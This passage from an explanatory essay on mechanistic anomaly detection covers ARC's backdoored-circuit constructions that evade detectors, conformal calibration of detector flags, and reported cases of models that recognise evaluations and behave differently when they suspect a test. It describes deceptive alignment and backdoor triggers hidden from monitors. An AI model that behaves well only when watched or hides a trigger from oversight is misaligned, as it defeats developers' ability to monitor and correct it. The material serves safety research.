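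Christiano and colleagues call this defense mechanistic because it examines how the tree computes its output on the test input and doesn't run the tree on any other input. They warn that such defenses can be hard to design. Thomas Read found an example in which the original formula is xₙ AND xₙ₋₁. The backdoored formula starts with v₁ = x₁, then computes

vₖ = (vₖ₋₁ OR (xₙ AND xₖ)) AND xₖ

for each k up to n − 1, and outputs the last v. The two formulas disagree only when xₙ is 0 and all the other bits are 1. But on random inputs, every gate in the backdoored formula receives each possible pattern of inputs at least one time in eight. A detector that looks for rare patterns at single gates therefore finds nothing.

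Rewriting the backdoored formula as (x₁ AND … AND xₙ₋₁) OR (xₙ AND xₙ₋₁) exposes the trigger, because the first part is almost never 1 on a random input. Comparing distant parts of the original formula would also expose it, because a late vₖ equals xₙ AND xₖ on nearly all inputs, but on the trigger vₖ is 1 although xₙ is 0. The per-input gap would detect this if the explanation stated what vₖ normally represents. An attribution or activation signature might also detect it if its distance measure accounts for how xₙ and vₖ normally vary together.

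### Consequences for explanations and attributions

The theorem about circuits doesn't depend on how a detector defines the normal mechanism. ARC notes that Boolean circuits are essentially as expressive as neural networks, so every fast general-purpose detector will fail on some possible networks.

Causal scrubbing could fail before any test input arrives, because an obfuscated model may have a correct explanation that no fast search can find. Attribution signatures and influence don't require such a search, so they would instead fail at scoring. Any score the defender can compute in polynomial time would look as ordinary for the backdoored circuit on its trigger as for the original circuit on a random input.

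A defender with outside information can get around this limit. The defender in the game knows only what the given function reveals about f. If she also knew the correct output on x\*, she could compare it with the actual output. We can use such information to measure the per-input gap for pictures of airplanes, but not for the diamond in the vault.

### Attackers and ordinary training

An attacker designed the undefendable circuits, so their existence doesn't show that ordinary training produces anything like them. ARC thinks training is rather unlikely to produce such a precise construction. Keenan and colleagues detected many backdoors that came from poisoned training data, which also suggests that trained mechanisms are often separable. However, ARC considers it much more plausible that a trained network is obfuscated in a looser sense, since researchers still can't interpret most of what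 networks compute.

The positive results don't transfer directly either. ARC studies backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and badly when it detects clues that training is over. Training would probably remove this behavior if it happened often on training inputs, so ARC considers it reasonable to assume that ε is small enough for an unlimited defender to win. But the voting method works because the trigger is random, and a deceptive model would select its own trigger. Retraining copies of the model could also reproduce the deception, in which case the bad output would win the vote.

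A developer has one advantage over the defender in the game, because she can observe the whole training process. Anyone who knew the secret key could easily detect the backdoor in the circuit construction, and a record of training might help in a similar way. Winer describes a plan to identify new structures as training adds them to the weights. He believes that without such monitoring, probes won't withstand an adversary.

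### Could training have learned the distinction?

In reply to the worry that some mechanisms are inseparable, ARC argues that if no efficient test can tell good actions from tampering, training could not learn such a test even from perfect labels. Every approach that relies on telling the two apart would then fail, including interpretability. ARC also thought that the known cases where its methods for finding explanations break down were probably ones where no efficient test exists. On this view, we should expect a detector to succeed only where training could have learned the distinction from labels.

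I think the obfuscated circuit is an exception to this argument. One labeled example of the trigger is enough to learn the test "does the input equal x\*?", but without the label no fast defender can detect the trigger. So a distinction can be easy to learn from labels even though a fast anomaly detector, which has no labels, can't detect it. ARC could answer that a developer who watched the training would know more than this defender.

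One could say that a model which can't distinguish tampering from protection doesn't "know" it is tampering, so the failure is one of ability, not alignment. Christiano resists this conclusion because a planner could still search through actions until it found one that the model approved, and the result could be just as catastrophic. In that case he would look for some other feature of tampering to exploit. For example, developers might make the sensors so robust that nobody could tamper with them by accident, then show that any system that tampers on purpose must be able to tell the difference.

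ARC now relies on a related bet, that explaining a behavior is not much harder than finding it. If so, a search run alongside training could find the explanation as training finds the behavior. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano takes some encouragement from the history of mathematics, but he puts the odds at less than 50-50.

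## Turning a score into a flag

All the detectors described so far produce a number, such as a gap, a distance or a correlation. To turn that number into a flag, a developer has to choose a cut-off. She also needs to know how often normal outputs will cross it and what a crossing means.

### Calibrating on held-out trusted inputs

Whoever builds the detector can hold out some trusted inputs, build it from the rest, and then score the held-out inputs. Suppose there are 99 held-out inputs, and a test input gets a higher anomaly score than all of them. If the test input is normal and comes from the same source, each of the 100 inputs is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance of this result is 1/100, or less if scores can tie.

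This figure is the test input's p-value, which limits how often a normal input would get a score this extreme. With n held-out inputs, the formula is

p = (1 + number of held-out scores at least as high) / (n + 1).

A detector that flags inputs with a p-value of 0.01 or less will wrongly flag at most 1 percent of normal inputs. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) analyzes this method. The method works whatever the score's distribution, so a detector can use the Mahalanobis distance even if attribution signatures don't follow a Gaussian distribution.

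The 1 percent is an average over all the sets of inputs the developer might have held out. Bates and colleagues point out that she has only one set, which may be unlucky. With 99 held-out inputs and a cut-off at the highest score, there is about a 14 percent chance that her real false alarm rate is above 2 percent. With 999 inputs and a cut-off at the tenth-highest score, that chance is below 1 percent. Bates and colleagues also offer adjusted p-values that hold with a stated level of confidence for a single held-out set, but a detector that uses them sometimes misses more anomalies.

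With n held-out inputs, the p-value can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1), so a false alarm rate of one in a million requires 999,999 of them. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) describes ways to get smaller p-values from the same data. One is to fit a smooth curve to the held-out scores, which removes the lower limit but also the guarantee.

A false alarm rate of 1 percent doesn't show that the score has anything to do with mechanisms. A detector that gave every input a random number would have the same rate, and it would catch only 1 percent of anomalies. In the wing-and-trigger model, the per-input gap is 0 on every trusted input. With 99 held-out inputs, a triggered picture without a wing gets a p-value of 1/100. A picture with both a wing and the trigger has a gap of 0 and gets a p-value of 1, so no cut-off can separate it from the trusted inputs.

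### When test inputs come from a different source

The guarantee fails if the test inputs differ from the held-out ones in subject or difficulty. EleutherAI created such a difference on purpose in its experiments on quirky models, putting easy questions in the trusted set and hard ones in the test set. Suppose 1 percent of easy questions and 10 percent of hard ones cross the cut-off, even though the model answers all of them normally. A developer who calibrated on easy questions would expect a false alarm rate of 1 percent but get 10 percent on hard ones.

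*Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) describes the same problem in particle physics. Physicists who look for a new particle in one range of masses can calibrate their anomaly detector on collisions from neighboring ranges. If ordinary collisions were alike in both ranges, their p-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, but the p-values were uneven. The size of the difference can't be known in advance and has to be measured. A developer could run the same check on a language model, using unfamiliar questions that she has good reason to consider normal.

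The physicists corrected the problem by giving more weight to the calibration data that most resembled the test data. Suppose 90 percent of the held-out questions are easy and 10 percent are hard, while users ask equal numbers of both. Each easy question then gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each hard one a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. Weighting raises the share of held-out questions that cross the cut-off from 1.9 percent to 5.5 percent, which is the correct rate for these users.

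Weighting makes the estimate less precise because a few examples count for much more than the rest. Here, 100 held-out questions provide about as much information as 36 equally weighted ones. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026) notes that weighted p-values also lack a property that the usual method for limiting the share of false flags relies on, so they need a modified method. If a subject never occurs in the held-out set, there are no examples of it to give more weight to.

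### Tests that judge a circuit

Calibration compares an input with other inputs. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, also use statistical tests, but they judge a circuit over a whole dataset. They propose three strict tests:

- Equivalence: on a random example, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to do better than the other.
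- Independence: once the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains should have no statistical relation to the full model's performance.
- Minimality: removing any connection should matter more than removing a random connection that the researchers added themselves.

They applied the tests to two circuits that researchers had built into a model and to four that researchers had found in trained models.

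| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both built-in circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Next Python parameter | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Person receiving something | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The failed circuits still did far better than chance. The last two reproduced the model's behavior better than random circuits with 90 percent as many connections as the whole model. But they contained unnecessary parts. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the connections from the later-year circuit without making it less faithful.

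Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no clear violation, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often these tests miss a real one. Even a circuit that actually meets all three criteria can be irrelevant to a particular output. If the dataset contains no triggers, the tests don't show what the model does when one appears.

Calibration limits how often a detector flags normal inputs, even if its explanation of the model's normal mechanism is false. Evidence that the explanation is true gives the developer a reason to think that a different mechanism produced a flagged output, and not just that the output's score is unusual.

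### Ten anomalies in a million requests

If anomalies are rare enough, most flags will be false even at a false alarm rate of 1 percent. Suppose a model receives a million requests and ten of them trigger an anomalous mechanism. Even if the detector catches all ten, it also flags 1 percent of the other 999,990, which is about 10,000, so only about one flag in a thousand is real.

A high AUROC can hide this problem. An AUROC of 0.999 means a random normal input outranks a random anomaly one time in a thousand. Among a million normal inputs, about 1,000 would rank above an anomaly on average. At 0.936, the average AUROC of EleutherAI's best detector on Mistral, about 64,000 would. That detector also learned from test batches in which Bob-like names were as common as Alice-like ones. Ten anomalies in a million inputs would hardly change the variance of the batch, so the detector would probably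 do worse when anomalies are that rare.

Hennhöfer and colleagues argue that the share of flags that are false is often what matters in practice. The standard way to limit this share is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the p-values of all m test inputs from lowest to highest and finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most α × k/m, where α is the acceptable share of false flags. It then flags the k inputs with the lowest p-values. Bates and colleagues proved that, with conformal p-values, this procedure keeps the average share of false flags at or below α, even though the p-values all depend on the same held-out set.

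In a demonstration by Hennhöfer and colleagues with 1,000 held-out examples and α set to 20 percent, the detector found 99 percent of the anomalies, and 18 percent of its flags were false. The same settings would usually flag nothing in a million requests with ten anomalies. The lowest possible p-value is 1/1,001, and the procedure would need almost 5,000 requests at that value before it flagged any. Only about 1,000 normal requests would share that value with the anomalies. To find the ten anomalies with only about one false flag in ten, the developer would need roughly a million held-out inputs and a score that ranks the anomalies above nearly all of them.

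Combining detectors could reduce false alarms. If two detectors each had a false alarm rate of 1 percent and their false alarms were independent, both would flag only about 100 of the million normal requests. But an unfamiliar but normal request might well produce both an unusual activation and an unusual attribution signature, so the false alarms probably aren't independent.

The acceptable number of false flags depends on what happens to the flagged inputs. Johnston and colleagues want to find suspicious training examples so that developers can investigate or discard them. Discarding 10,000 harmless examples out of a million does little harm, much less than blocking 10,000 harmless requests from users. Johnston and colleagues conclude that anomaly detection may be effective where the stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses will probably need better detectors and better ways to evaluate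 them.

### What the trusted set must guarantee

A correct output doesn't show that an input belongs in the trusted set. If the held-out inputs include some that the model handles by the anomalous mechanism, they raise the cut-off for everything else.

Suppose a detector separates triggered from normal inputs perfectly, but 50 of the 1,000 held-out inputs are triggered. For a new triggered input to get a p-value of at most 0.01, no more than nine of those 50 can score higher. Its score is equally likely to take any of 51 places among them, so the detector catches only about 20 percent (10 in 51) of triggered inputs. Keenan and colleagues found a much smaller loss in AUROC with 5 percent contamination of their reference set, but AUROC doesn't depend on where the developer puts the cut-off.

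Checking a random sample of inputs can put an upper bound on the contamination if the checker can recognize the anomalous mechanism. If 3,000 random inputs are all clean, the developer can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about one in a thousand are contaminated. She needs a similar bound to choose ε for ARC's least-explained rule. But if she could recognize the mechanism from an input and its output, she wouldn't need the detector.

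The other option is to control how the data is generated. The owner of the vault could collect her trusted recordings while guards watch both the diamond and the cameras. This makes the recordings more trustworthy but less varied, because thieves are unlikely to try anything while guards are present. The detector will raise more false alarms once the guards have gone.

### Trusted data from models that suspect a test

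Developers often collect their most carefully checked data in tests, and current models often suspect they are being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute says that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). In 96 percent of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026).

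A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that thought, but there is evidence that some models do act on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2, where readings of the model's internal state connected its awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 percent of the transcripts. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't report the size or direction of the effect on behavior.

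OpenAI measured such a difference by comparing how six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real work. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models mentioned being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test cases and 4.6 to 23.5 percent of real ones. They respected warnings less often in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Their guesses about the test's purpose seem to have mattered. They succeeded 61.3 percent of the time when they guessed correctly, but only 22.8 percent when they wrongly thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions.

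These sources don't discuss mechanistic anomaly detection, but one can infer from them that trusted data collected in tests may teach a detector the wrong mechanism. Suppose a model behaves well if it wants to or if it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in almost every trusted case, its good behavior comes either from the suspicion alone or from the suspicion alongside a desire that would have been enough by itself, and the outputs are the same either way. In real use, the model often doesn't suspect a test. A detector that had learned the suspicion as part of the normal mechanism could then flag good behavior that comes from the desire alone, which is the better cause. It could also accept good behavior that comes only from the suspicion.

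The developer could keep only the trusted cases in which the model shows no sign of suspicion. If that left 40 of 1,000 held-out inputs, no p-value could be lower than 1/41. She would also need a reliable way to detect suspicion that the model doesn't mention. Data from real use would contain less suspicion, but nobody has checked the mechanism on that data. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a compromise in which models continue real conversations using simulated tools, but mistakes in the simulation can still reveal the test, and more capable models are better at noticing them.

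### A clever defense is as new as tampering

Even a clean trusted set can't contain every harmless mechanism. For example, if nobody tried to rob the vault in the trusted cases, those cases include no clever defenses. ARC worries that a detector may be too sensitive and flag such a defense as readily as it flags tampering.

The calibrated error rate doesn't cover flags on requests that involve new but harmless reasons, because it applies only to inputs from the same source as the trusted set. If 1 percent of a million real requests were of this kind, a detector that flagged them all would add 10,000 flags to those raised by chance.

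ARC suggests that this may be acceptable when the aim is to catch a model that behaves well only in training. People could examine every unfamiliar case, or shut the system down and retrain it on the flagged example. But ARC also warns that even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe in some high-stakes situations, and that people may be unable to judge the flagged case. An AI that had to avoid new mechanisms could still be very capable, as long as the link from the diamond to the camera stayed the same.

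ARC's idea of comparing the camera with a pressure plate could help with the vault, where the owner wants to allow new defenses. With only a camera, a single chain of causes runs from "nobody steals the diamond" to "the diamond is safe" to "the camera shows a diamond", and nothing in it marks the diamond's safety as the part that matters. If the owner defines the normal reason for the camera's image as the absence of a thief, she rejects every successful defense.

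The pressure plate gives her a second causal chain. She can trace the camera and plate readings backward and look for the first point where their causes meet. When nobody tries to steal the diamond, they meet at "the diamond is safe", and they also meet there when a clever defense stops a thief. Tampering affects the camera and the plate by separate routes that don't pass through that point. The detector can therefore accept the defense and reject the tampering, although both are new to it.

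A thief's plan to fool both sensors is also a common cause of their readings, so the proposal works only if the least-explained rule can separate the plan's effect on each sensor from its effect on their agreement.

The readings may also share the wrong cause. For two cameras, the shared cause might be "something that looks like a diamond is in the vault", which is equally true of a fake. Adding a pressure plate helps because the fake must then have the right weight too. In one of ARC's toy problems, diamond-colored objects end up in front of the cameras, and a different object with the diamond's weight later ends up on the plate. The camera and plate readings then have separate causes. If a single object had both the right color and the right weight, it might be their shared cause. ARC expects the real world to have many more relationships that could narrow down the meaning of "the diamond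 is safe", but each one requires another sensor whose normal readings depend on the diamond.

For many outputs, it isn't clear what the second sensor would be. When a language model gives harmless advice, there may be no independent reading that depends on the same good reason. The developer then has no shared cause to look for, and must treat a new good reason with as much suspicion as a new bad one.
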